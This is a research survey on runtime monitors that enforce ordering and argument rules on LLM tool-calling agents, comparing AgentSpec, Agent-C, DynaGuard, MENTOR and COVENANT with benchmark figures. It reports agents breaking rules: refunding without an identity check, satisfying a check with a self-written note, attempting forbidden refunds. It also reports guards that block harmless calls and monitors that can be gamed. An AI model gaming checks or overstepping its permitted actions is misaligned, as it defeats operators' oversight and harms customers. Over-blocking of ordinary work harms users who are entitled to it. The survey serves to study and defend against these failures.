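Removing the refund tool leaves nine choices at each step, and 9⁶ = 531,441. For the ordering rule, start with the sequences that contain neither a refund nor an identity check. There are 8⁶ = 262,144 of them, and all comply. The other 737,856 divide equally between those in which the first check comes before the first refund and those in which it comes after, because swapping the names of the two tools turns one group into the other. So 368,928 more comply, which makes 631,072. (With ordinary "until"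 in place of the weak form, only those 368,928 would comply.)

The ordering rule permits everything the shorter allowlist permits, plus 99,631 sequences in which the agent checks the customer's identity and pays. These are about 21% of all sequences with a refund. In 14,634 of them, the agent pays more than once, which the shop probably did not intend.

These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to break a rule, because a model doesn't choose its calls at random. They also don't measure usefulness, because the ordering rule limits what the agent may do without directing it towards the result. For example, a sequence of six calls to `get_policy` complies, and 84% of the sequences the rule permits contain no refund.

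### Arguments, stored records and the path so far

In run D the agent refunded the wrong item, and no rule about tool names can catch that mistake. The shop needs a rule about arguments, such as "the amount must equal the price of the item reported broken", and the monitor needs access to the order record to apply it. If the shop also has a rule that total refunds may never exceed what the customer paid, the monitor must keep a running total as well.

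Kaptein and colleagues give a general form that covers all the rules so far. They define a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ)

whose value, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the next action would violate the policy. *A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P* the path so far, *s*\* the proposed action with its arguments, and Σ the records that the monitor keeps about all agents. For the refund rule, π is 1 if *s*\* is a refund and *P* contains no successful identity check, and 0 otherwise. An allowlist is the special case that ignores *P*, Σ and the arguments. An instruction in the prompt does not fit the form at all, because it does not evaluate any action.

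The proposed action *s*\* does not include its result, because the action has not happened yet. A monitor can detect that the agent is about to check a customer's identity, but it cannot determine whether the customer passed until the check has run, so it has to read results as well as calls.

The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision. It need not reread the whole path. The monitor can store one yes-or-no value for the refund rule, and a count for a limit on the number of refunds. Kaptein and colleagues expect this to work for most practical rules, although their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

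Values between 0 and 1 allow for graded rules. In one of their examples, the score for sending data outside the organisation is the highest sensitivity of anything the agent has read, divided by the top of the scale. An agent that had read a file of sensitivity 3 out of 5 would score 0.6. They combine the scores of all policies as

*v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π<sub>*j*</sub>)

and interpret *v* as the probability that the action violates at least one. Two policies that each score 0.5 give 0.75. This is correct only if the possible violations are independent. If both policies respond to the same mistake, the true probability is 0.5 and the formula overstates it. With yes-or-no rules the problem disappears, because a single 1 makes the total 1.

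A rule can also cover the state of the agent's environment during the run. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent editing documents runs a tampered script, `audit.py`. The script creates an unauthorised directory, which a later clean-up step deletes. The log records only that the script ran, and the final state is clean. The paper's system, RAS-Eval, inspects the environment at each step, so the rule "always, the directory does not exist" fails as soon as the directory appears. To limit overhead, it checks only the facts used in the rules. RAS-Eval grades runs and does not block actions, but a monitor could apply the same kind of rule before the next call.

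### Where information came from

The shop could stop blocking run C by accepting an identity check recorded in the case notes, but the rule would have to depend on who wrote the note, because the agent can write notes too. Otherwise the agent could call `write_note` with the text "identity confirmed by telephone", then `read_notes`, then `issue_refund`, and satisfy the rule. This could happen without any intent to cheat, for example if the agent wrote down a customer's own claim to have passed the check.

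The FORGE system of Palumbo and colleagues supports rules of this kind. It records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a database language in which a relation can refer to itself, so a rule can follow influence through a chain of any length. A version for the shop might read:

```
Deny(a)     :- Refund(a), not Verified(a).
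Verified(a) :- DependsOn(a, e), CheckPassed(e).
Verified(a) :- DependsOn(a, n), IdentityNote(n), WrittenByStaff(n).
```

The first line blocks any refund that doesn't count as verified. Under the other lines, a refund counts as verified if either a successful check or a staff member's identity note may have influenced it. A full version would also require the check and the refund to concern the same customer.

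The graph is needed when several agents work at once. Suppose the shop has a records agent that reads confidential customer files and a purchasing agent that emails suppliers, and it wants no confidential information to reach a supplier. If the monitor uses one time-ordered log for both agents and forbids outside email after a confidential file has been read, it will block the purchasing agent's email after the records agent opens a file, even if the two have exchanged nothing. If the monitor checks a separate log for each agent, it can miss a leak. The records agent could send a summary of a file to the purchasing agent, which then emails it to a supplier, and the purchasing agent's log would show no confidential file being read.

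Palumbo and colleagues avoid both errors by recording a partial order, in which some pairs of events have no order. One event comes before another if the same agent or tool produced both in that order, if the later event followed the receipt of a message, or if a tool call led to a result that was then used. These links can also order events through a chain. Two events that no chain connects count as simultaneous, whatever their order in a log.

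The graph records possible rather than actual influence. When a model produces a message, FORGE links it to everything in the history the model received. After an agent has read a confidential file, all its later emails therefore count as influenced by that file. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) explains why a monitor must be somewhat cautious in this way. Whether a secret affected an email depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, which cannot be determined from a single run. Monitors that guard against leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which also blocks some harmless messages.

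### What a monitor can stop

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A rule *P* is a safety property if every run *t* that breaks it has already broken it after some finite number of steps, so that no continuation can repair the damage:

if *t* ∉ *P*, there is a step *i* such that *t*[..*i*]*u* ∉ *P* for every continuation *u*

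Here *t*[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run. The refund rule qualifies because run B breaks it at the second call, and no later step can undo the violation. Basin (2012) lists access rules that depend on a program's history among the standard examples of safety properties.

The confirmation rule does not qualify, because the agent may still send the message later. If the monitor allows the refund, the agent might stop without sending the confirmation. Blocking can prevent this only by refusing every refund, including those the agent would have confirmed.

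Whether a rule can be enforced during a run depends on when a violation shows, not on how many sequences the rule permits. In the six-call count, the confirmation and identity rules each permit 631,072 sequences, because reversing a sequence turns "a message after every refund" into "a message before every refund".

Schneider represents enforceable rules as security automata, which are state machines in which a missing arrow means a refusal. The refund rule needs two states:

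```
     any other call                               any call,
     except issue_refund                          including issue_refund
          +------+                                     +------+
          |      |                                     |      |
          v      |                                     v      |
start -> [ NOT VERIFIED ] --- successful check ---> [ VERIFIED ]
```

The monitor begins in "not verified" and moves to "verified" when the identity check tool returns success. A failed check leaves the state unchanged. Run A passes through both states. In run B the agent proposes `issue_refund` in "not verified", which has no arrow for that call, so the monitor stops it. The monitor stops run C in the same way, since `read_notes` does not change the state. If one agent serves several customers in a run, the monitor needs a copy of the automaton for each customer. Otherwise,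 verifying one customer would allow refunds for all of them.

For larger rules, Schneider uses variables instead of drawn states. A monitor can then keep a running total of refunds in a variable, since drawing a separate state for every possible total would be impractical.

Some safety properties can't be enforced in practice. "No customer waits more than 60 seconds for a reply" is a safety property, since a wait of 61 seconds permanently violates it, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. Enforcement also requires that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that the word "refund" in the rule covers every way money can leave the shop.

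### When the verdict comes

In the standard scheme, which *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) describes, a monitor gives one of three verdicts on an unfinished run: true, false or undecided. The refund rule starts as undecided. It becomes false if the agent pays before a check succeeds, and true once a check succeeds, because no later call can break it. The requirement "eventually, send a message" becomes true when the agent sends one, and it cannot become false while the run continues.

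The verdict on the confirmation rule stays undecided throughout a run, because the agent may issue another refund even after a confirmation. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a rule monitorable if, from any point in a run, some continuation leads to a definite verdict. Safety properties are monitorable, and so are rules like "eventually, send a message", which a finite number of steps can satisfy. The confirmation rule is not monitorable for runs that never end, but agents' runs do end, so a program can judge the rule then. The system in *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks the rules that it can decide before each call and leaves the others until the run is over.

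The shop can turn part of a liveness property, such as the confirmation rule, into a prohibition by treating the end of the run as an action. "Do not close the case while a refund lacks a confirmation" is a safety property, and the monitor can enforce it by rejecting the agent's attempt to finish. DECLARE has a milder version, which warns users before they close a case with an unmet optional rule of this kind.

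The shop could also forbid every call except `send_message` after a refund. Schneider gives a similar example, in which the only thing a seller may do after taking a payment is provide the service. Under either rule, the agent or seller can still do nothing. An agent may crash or run out of steps after the refund, and then the customer gets no confirmation.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

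Schneider's monitors can only stop a program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, asked what a monitor could enforce if it could also change the stream of actions. They compare four types:

| Type of monitor | What it can do | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | End the run | Ends run B at the refund |
| Suppression automaton | End the run or drop single actions | Drops the refund and lets the agent continue |
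| Insertion automaton | End the run or add actions | Sends a confirmation that the agent omitted |
| Edit automaton | All of these | Holds the refund until the confirmation is ready, then releases both |

They require that the monitor's output obey the rule, and that runs which already obey it keep their meaning. How much the extra powers help depends on how strictly one reads the second requirement. If each acceptable action must take effect before the program proposes its next one, and the program might attempt any sequence of actions, then all four types enforce exactly the safety properties, so an edit automaton can enforce no more than one that only stops the run.

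If the monitor may delay actions, an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs that a program can evaluate. It holds actions back until the sequence so far satisfies the property, then releases them. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a market where a customer takes apples and pays for them, in either order. The automaton releases the two actions together, so nobody can take apples without paying.

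In principle, a monitor could enforce an outcome check in the same way, by holding back every action until the final state was right. But an agent chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one, and Ligatti and colleagues note that delay usually changes how a program behaves when it needs results before it can continue. If the monitor held back `get_order`, the agent would have no order to work on. A monitor can more easily hold back actions whose results the agent does not need, such as an outgoing message, or let the agent work on a copy of the database. It cannot hold back an identity check, because the customer has to receive the questions to answer them.

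Adding actions has limits too. The monitor could send a standard confirmation at the end of a run, and a duplicate would do little harm if the agent had already sent one. But it could not insert a successful identity check, because it does not have the customer's answers. Ligatti and colleagues mention passwords and secret keys as things a monitor may be unable to supply.

The monitor built by Crouse and colleagues can freely remove and add text because the text has had no effect outside the program. With tool calls, the practical choice is often to refuse a single call and tell the agent why. Schneider points out that letting a program try a different step does not enlarge the set of rules a monitor can enforce. It can still make a large difference to whether the task gets done. In the drug-label test by Palumbo and colleagues, the agent got approval after each refusal and then answered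 correctly.

### Outcomes and irreversible actions

The shop's outcome check, "the right amount is on the original card", fails at the start of every run because the agent has not paid anything yet. A monitor that stopped a run whenever the check failed would stop run A at its first call. The check can also pass and later fail if the agent pays a second time, so its result is final only when the run ends.

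The delay does little harm if somebody can undo the agent's work. When an agent edits a copy of a database, the shop can run the outcome check at the end and discard the copy if the check fails. But if the agent sends a payment to a stranger's card, the check would report the error after the money had gone. Dantas and colleagues give a mistaken medication recommendation and an unauthorised transaction as examples of steps that may be impossible to reverse.

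Some failures can be detected before the run ends because they are irreversible. Once the money has gone to a stranger and the shop cannot recover it, nothing the agent does afterwards can produce an acceptable result. An outcome requirement therefore includes the safety property that the agent must never take a step that makes the required outcome impossible. To enforce this property, the monitor must predict the effect of a call before allowing it. This is feasible for `issue_refund`, because the monitor can compare the amount and the card with the order, but it is much harder for an email or a program that the agent has written.

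When the monitor cannot predict the effect of an irreversible call, the shop can require evidence before the call, such as an identity check or a manager's approval. This path rule replaces an outcome check that nobody can run yet. It reduces the risk of a bad payment but does not eliminate it, as run D shows. Dantas and colleagues found a similar limit in their survey, where monitoring during the run was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a task.

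The shop can also put the irreversible call last, so that the agent chooses the item, works out the amount and drafts the message before the monitor examines the payment. Some tasks do not allow this order. For example, a patient advocate has to give a clinic the patient's details before the clinic can book an evaluation, so the irreversible step comes in the middle of the task, and the consent rule has to apply there.

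## Do rules on the order of actions make agents comply, and at what cost?

Agents comply with rules that a monitor can check, because the monitor can block nearly every call that breaks them. The effect on completed work is harder to predict. In one 2026 experiment, enforcement raised the share of correct answers by 40 percentage points for one model and lowered it by 30 for another. The effect depends largely on what the agent can do after a refusal, which differs between the four systems below.

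### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, presented a rule language for agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to test, and a response if the condition holds. The shop's refund rule would look like this:

```
rule @check_before_refund
trigger
    issue_refund
check
    !identity_verified
enforce
    stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and `identity_verified` is a short program that reads the run so far and returns true or false. Whoever writes a rule chooses whether AgentSpec ends the run, asks a person whether to proceed, carries out an action fixed in advance, or tells the model which rule it was about to break and has it choose again. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is a verified family member, the payment goes through. Otherwise the agent has to wait for the user's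 confirmation.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written AgentSpec rules on a coding agent, a robot agent and a self-driving system. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files, and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs (79%). Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers read the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one flag in six would have blocked a harmless program without a person to overrule it.

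With rules, the robot agent carried out no hazardous instructions, compared with between 0% and 79% without them, depending on the type of hazard. But the share of harmless tasks it completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One likely reason is that some rules contain allowlists. For example, the robot may pour water only onto listed objects such as houseplants, so it can't pour onto a harmless object that the rule's author forgot to list. The driving system obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios built around known violations.

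Most of the AgentSpec rules that Wang and colleagues describe concern a single action, such as where a robot pours, rather than what the agent did earlier. AgentSpec was less reliable on ordering rules when other researchers later tested it against their own systems.

### Making the model choose a different call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a monitor for ordering rules. Its rules can refer to a call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the current contents of the database. In its notation, the refund rule might read:

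```
before(
    issue_refund(order=o), True,
    i:verify_identity(customer=c),
    output(i) == "success" && state(owner(o)) == c
)
```

Under this rule, the customer who owns order *o* must have passed an identity check before any refund for that order. `True` means the rule covers all refunds, and `owner` is a function the shop writes to look up the order in its database.

Agent-C translates the rules and the run so far into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call *c* after a trace *t*, a solver called Z3 tests whether

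[*t* followed by *c*] ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, where Ψ stands for the rules. "Satisfiable" means that at least one way of continuing the run fits both the recorded events and the rules. In run B, no continuation can supply the earlier identity check, so Agent-C rejects the refund. A missing confirmation makes the formula unsatisfiable only when the agent tries to finish and Agent-C adds an end marker to the record. The run then ends with an error status.

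After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model write another. With open-weight models, a developer can read and change the probability of each possible next token (a small piece of text), so Agent-C can delete the rejected call and make the model less likely to write it again. Providers of closed models don't give this access, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt and take a new sample. If all retries fail, it inserts a harmless call that adds an error message to the model's history.

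In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench. The agents had the policy in their prompt whether or not the monitor was running.

| Model and domain | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with it | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
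| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In the paper's overall figures, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The compliance averages include 34 extra tasks in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. On the 165 ordinary tasks, both models already complied in about 86% of runs. The table implies lower utility on these ordinary tasks, rising from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Utility rises by three to five points on either calculation.

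Utility is the share of runs that reach the required outcome and obey the policy. A run that reaches the outcome but breaks a rule counts as a failure, so utility can rise even if the agent completes no more tasks. In the shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of runs without Agent-C, and its utility rose by 3.9 points with it, so the whole gain could come from making already successful runs compliant. In the airline, it broke a rule in 30% of runs without Agent-C, but its utility rose by only 1.5 points. Most of the airline runs that Agent-C made compliant probably still failed for other reasons.

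The 100% compliance score is also less impressive than it looks. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C allows satisfies its formal rules, and they measure compliance against those same rules, so a program without bugs should score 100%. The formal rules can be looser than the written policy. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formula accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". Some rules also rely on what the agent reports. Where the policy requires the customer's approval, the agent records it by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`, and a rule about tool calls cannot verify that the customer agreed.

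The Agent-C monitor made a larger difference when customers tried to cheat. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Without the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With the monitor, it refused and passed the case to a human. In 17 shop tasks designed to tempt the agent into harm, the monitor reduced the share of runs with the harmful action from 29% to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 4% to zero for GPT-5.

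Weaker models gained more. For the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the paper also compares Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent is following a policy.

| Guard on Qwen3-32B | Shop compliance | Shop utility | Airline compliance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
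| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

DynaGuard doubled compliance in the shop but cut utility by more than half. An operator who tracked only compliance would have counted that as a success. AgentSpec allowed violations in about a fifth of airline runs, but its utility there was higher than Agent-C's by the equivalent of one or two tasks in 50.

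### Warning the agent or ending its run

Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of responding to a violation in July 2026, using the same rules for both. They measure compliance with a weighted score:

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

A rule about the whole sequence of calls has a weight of 4. A rule about the order of two calls, or about how many times the agent makes a call, has a weight of 3. The weight is 2 for choosing the right branch, 1.5 for copying arguments correctly from the prompt, and 1 for getting every argument exactly right. With one rule of each kind, the weights total 14.5, so a run that breaks only the whole-sequence rule scores 1 − 4/14.5 = 0.72, and a run that gets only a computed argument wrong scores 0.93. The low weight on computed arguments keeps one early arithmetic error from ruining the score. Because a run that breaks a rule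 still gets partial credit, an average of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of runs broke no rule.

The tasks are synthetic. Each one gives the agent a procedure with loops, branches or lists, and tools with names like `tool_a` that do simple arithmetic. A program carries out the procedure correctly, and the rules come from its trace. Seven open-weight models each did 360 runs in each of three settings:

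- In the baseline, the agent works without interference and a program scores the run afterwards.
- In the warning setting, the monitor refuses a forbidden call and explains why. If the agent's next call is exactly the same, the monitor treats it as a deliberate decision and lets it through.
- In the termination setting, the monitor refuses forbidden calls and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

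Accuracy in the table is the share of runs with the right final answer.

| Model | Compliance score: baseline / warning / termination | Accuracy: baseline / warning / termination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 33% / 30% / 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 0.96 / 0.88 | 51% / 91% / 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.80 | 43% / 40% / 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 0.87 / 0.53 | 56% / 79% / 33% |
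| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 0.90 / 0.94 | 99% / 84% / 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 94% / 71% / 64% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 0.89 / 0.72 | 83% / 77% / 60% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. They raised average accuracy by about two points, but only because large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash outweighed losses by the other five. Elkoussy and Perez describe termination as the worst setting for four of the seven models, but in their per-model results it produced the lowest compliance for three models and the lowest accuracy for five. Every model was less accurate with termination than without enforcement.

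Termination lowers accuracy and compliance because a run that the monitor ends gives no answer, and the required calls that the agent never reached count as broken rules. Warnings have more mixed effects. With warnings, Gemma-4-31B met the whole-sequence rule in 91% of runs, up from 29% at baseline, and its accuracy rose by 40 points. This model's wrong answers apparently came from doing the steps in the wrong order or stopping too early.

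In baseline runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro met the whole-sequence rule only 15% of the time but got the right answer 94% of the time, so it usually reached the answer by making calls in a different order. With the warnings, it followed the prescribed order in 66% of runs, but its accuracy fell by 23 percentage points. The shop may accept such a loss if the order matters for its own sake, as with an identity check. If the order was only meant to help the agent reach the right answer, enforcing it is counterproductive.

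Letting repeated calls through made little difference, since agents repeated a refused call after only about 2% of warnings. But retrying does use up calls. Gemma-4-26B-A4B made about ten more calls per run with warnings, and the limit was 20 to 60 calls, depending on task difficulty.

### Telling the agent what to do next

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, October 2026) combines blocking with advice. Its system is a shield, which in reinforcement learning means a program that checks each action a trained controller proposes and blocks the unsafe ones.

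In the main MENTOR example, a user asks an agent to book a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason. The company's travel manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. It permits business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and there is no economy seat. Language models translate the manual into formal rules once, and MENTOR then uses those rules for every task.

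MENTOR turns the rules about order into a two-player game on a graph. At some points in the graph the agent chooses a call, and at the others the environment determines the result, such as whether the distance is above or below 500 km or whether the booking succeeds. Each point records the requirements the rest of the run must still meet. Breaking a rule leads to a dead end, and the agent wins if it finishes with no outstanding duties.

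A program then computes a strategy template, which marks the calls at each of the agent's points in two ways. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. It is progressing if it helps to fulfil an open duty. For the travel manual, some of these marks are:

| Point in the run | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
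| Distance under 500 km | `book_flight`, `done` | `book_train` |
| Distance 500 km or more | `done` | `book_flight` |
| Flight or train confirmed | | `done` |

The agent may also make calls with neither mark, such as checking the distance a second time. MENTOR allows these calls and adds a reminder of what remains to be done. It blocks `done`, the call that ends the task, while any duty is unmet. Otherwise an agent could do nothing and end the task without breaking a prohibition. To avoid endless runs, MENTOR stops blocking `done` after a set number of calls (25 in the main tests).

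The template covers only the names of tools, so MENTOR checks arguments separately. In the example, Toronto to Chicago is 700 km, so a flight is acceptable, but business class is not. MENTOR blocks a business-class booking, uses Z3 to find a permitted value, and suggests the same flight in economy. Another language model, the labeler, converts the user's request and any free-text results into fixed categories such as "500 km or more". The rest of the check is deterministic, but its result can still be wrong if the labeler makes a mistake.

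MENTOR can give its advice as text in the tool's reply, or it can change the model's token probabilities, which again requires an open-weight model. It gives tokens that lead only to unsafe calls a probability of zero. For a token that continues a progressing call, it changes the probability *p* to *p* + 0.5*b* and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The counter *b* starts at 1 and grows with every step on which the agent doesn't make the call. If nothing else changes, a probability of 10% rises to 0.6/1.5 = 40% when *b* is 1, and to 1.1/2 = 55% when *b* is 2.

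Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on 191 tasks from a benchmark called MANTRA. The tasks cover IT operations, a fictional setting called Sneaky Sasquatch in which the agent treats patients, and adapted versions of the τ²-bench shop and airline. The agent has no live conversation with a customer, because MENTOR checks only tool calls, not what the agent says. A run succeeds if it both follows the manual and completes the task, so the results give no separate completion rate. The table shows the success rates, in percent, without MENTOR and then with its text advice.

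| Model and domain | A single run succeeds | All five runs succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, operations | 72 → 82 | 62 → 77 | 81 → 85 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Sneaky Sasquatch | 71 → 77 | 49 → 63 | 95 → 86 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, shop | 39 → 53 | 21 → 40 | 61 → 63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 47 → 65 | 34 → 61 | 73 → 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, operations | 76 → 78 | 64 → 72 | 89 → 85 |
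| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sneaky Sasquatch | 71 → 80 | 58 → 72 | 88 → 86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shop | 29 → 41 | 23 → 26 | 42 → 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, airline | 67 → 67 | 55 → 64 | 75 → 70 |

The standard errors are mostly five to eight points, so several of the smaller differences could be chance, but the pattern across the columns is still informative. MENTOR raised the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs in all eight rows, but in five of them it lowered the share that succeeded at least once. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the airline tasks, the success rate of a single run did not change. The shield made runs of the same task more alike, so more tasks always succeeded and more always failed. A wrong rule or label could have this effect, because it would block a good route every time.

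Rules about arguments can also catch failures that an outcome check misses. In another benchmark, SOP-Bench, one domain requires the agent to look up a patient's details, such as their insurance status, and then register the patient with the results. The simulated registration tool returns the correct stored answer whatever its inputs, and the grader doesn't check them. Anand and colleagues found that 68% of the "successful" runs by an unshielded Qwen3-8B contained a registration that didn't match the lookups. With MENTOR's text advice there were no such runs, because one of its rules blocks any mismatch.

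### What the agent does after a refusal

The systems differ most in what follows a forbidden call, and each response has its own way of losing work.

| Response | Where it occurs | How the task can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | AgentSpec (if the rule's author chooses it), AgentLTL's termination setting | The agent cannot correct its mistake or do the remaining steps. |
| Refuse and let the agent retry | AgentLTL's warning setting, AgentSpec as other researchers tested it | The agent keeps trying forbidden calls until it runs out of steps. |
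| Have the model write another call | Agent-C | The new call obeys the rules but may not bring the task closer to completion. |
| Refuse and suggest a call | MENTOR | The agent ignores the advice, or a wrong rule makes the advice wrong. |

Anand and colleagues saw many agents stall when a refusal came without advice on what to do instead. On a task where the user wanted business class but was entitled only to economy, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. DynaGuard gives reasons for its refusals, but they can be wrong. In one airline task, it blocked about 50 consecutive calls by Gemma 4, including simple searches, because the user had not confirmed them. The policy required confirmation only for changes to a booking, and the agent had no way to obtain it.

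The same researchers ran several guards on four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 E4B). These are plain averages of their single-run success rates over the four models and four MANTRA domains:

| Guard | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 36% |
| AgentSpec | 51% |
| MENTOR, text advice | 65% |
| MENTOR, changed probabilities | 63% |

MENTOR's text advice improved on the unguarded agent in all 16 combinations of model and domain, and AgentSpec did so in 12. AgentSpec did better than MENTOR in a few cases, such as Qwen3.6-27B on IT operations (84% against 79%). The two systems also use different rule languages, so advice alone does not explain the 14-point difference between their averages. MENTOR's developers ran the comparison and generated the AgentSpec rules with their own translation method.

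Text suggestions help only if the agent follows them. In one Sneaky Sasquatch task, Llama 3.1 8B tried to give a patient milk without checking the inventory. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested `check_inventory`. The model tried to give the milk again, made other calls, and never checked the inventory, so the patient went untreated. When MENTOR changed the token probabilities instead, the model checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient. The stronger open models generally did at least as well with text suggestions as with changed token probabilities.

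In these experiments, enforcement mainly helps agents complete more work if they often break rules and can recover after an action is blocked. Agents that already reach the right result have less to gain, and any unnecessary refusal can set them back. None of the four studies tested the strongest models of December 2026. If those models break fewer rules, a monitor will probably do less to increase their completed work, but it can still stop the remaining violations.

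### Delay and tokens

Kamath and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B took an average of 333 seconds per task on ordinary shop and airline tasks without a guard, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec's checks take only milliseconds, so most of its extra 76 seconds must come from the agent taking more steps or writing more text. Some of this extra work is useful, such as an identity check that the agent would otherwise have skipped.

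MENTOR also makes tasks take longer, although its delay per call is negligible, as Anand and colleagues say. For Qwen3-8B in the shop, a call took about 16 seconds without the shield and 13 with text advice. But with text advice the agent proposed 6.2 calls per task instead of 3.7, so a task took roughly 81 seconds instead of 59. When MENTOR changed the token probabilities, the agent proposed 12.4 calls and a task took about three minutes. The labeler costs 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per task with GPT-4.1 and less with GPT-4.1 mini. Each manual is translated only once, and the researchers used a Claude subscription costing $100 a month for this.

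Retries use more tokens with closed models, because the provider has to process the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues estimated the difference by running the open model Qwen3-8B with both retry methods. On the airline tasks, resending the prompt used an average of 6,522 input tokens and 899 output tokens each time the system called the agent, compared with 3,885 and 415 when Agent-C could delete and rewrite part of a tool call. Resending the prompt also lowered utility from 39.3% to 36.7%, while compliance stayed at 100%.

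## Do fixed workflows help or hinder a capable agent?

Ordering rules only limit what an agent does, but with a workflow graph, a program decides which step comes next and the agent carries it out. This control has substantially raised completion rates on office procedures, at least for mid-range models. It has also caused the same agents to fail tasks they could do alone, because the graph left something out. It is less clear whether better models still need the help. The strongest coding agents now succeed without a fixed workflow, but in some experiments on other tasks, structure helped a strong model as much as a weak one.

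### How a program steps an agent through a graph

The controlling program tracks the current step and shows the agent the instructions for it, the relevant history and the required answer format. The agent does the step and replies, and the program checks the reply. If the reply passes, the program records it and moves along the graph. Otherwise it stays on the same step and shows the agent what was wrong.

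Suppose the shop's graph runs from `get_order` to `verify_identity`, and from there to `issue_refund` if the check succeeds or `transfer_to_human` if it fails. After the agent fetches the order, the program offers it only the identity check, not the refund, so it can't make the mistake in run B. With only the ordering rule, the agent could first read the case notes, look up the returns policy or offer a replacement, and any of these might serve the customer better.

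A graph directs the agent as well as restricting it. This helps when the route is right, as it was for the patient-advocacy models that received a verified route.

### COVENANT: turning written instructions into a graph

Most companies have only instructions written for people, so someone has to draw the graph. COVENANT, which Wang and colleagues at Ant Group presented in July 2026, builds it from those instructions. A program splits the text at headings, numbered steps and paragraph breaks. A language model labels each piece and picks out the actions and conditions. Ordinary code then assembles them into a tree of sequences, steps and branches, and converts the tree into a graph.

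One COVENANT example is a weather assistant instructed to use the location if the user has given one and to look it up otherwise. An agent working alone tried to work out the location even though the user had asked about the Grand Canyon. Under COVENANT, the agent first answers only whether the user gave a location, and the controller then moves it to the weather tool. If the agent reports a temperature that the tool didn't return, the controller keeps it on that step.

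The guarantee behind the graph has two parts:

paths in the graph = paths in the tree ⊆ paths the instructions permit

Wang and colleagues prove the equality. The second part is an assumption, because it depends on the language model reading the instructions correctly. The assumption rules out forbidden paths in the tree, but the tree may still omit acceptable ones, such as the path in run C.

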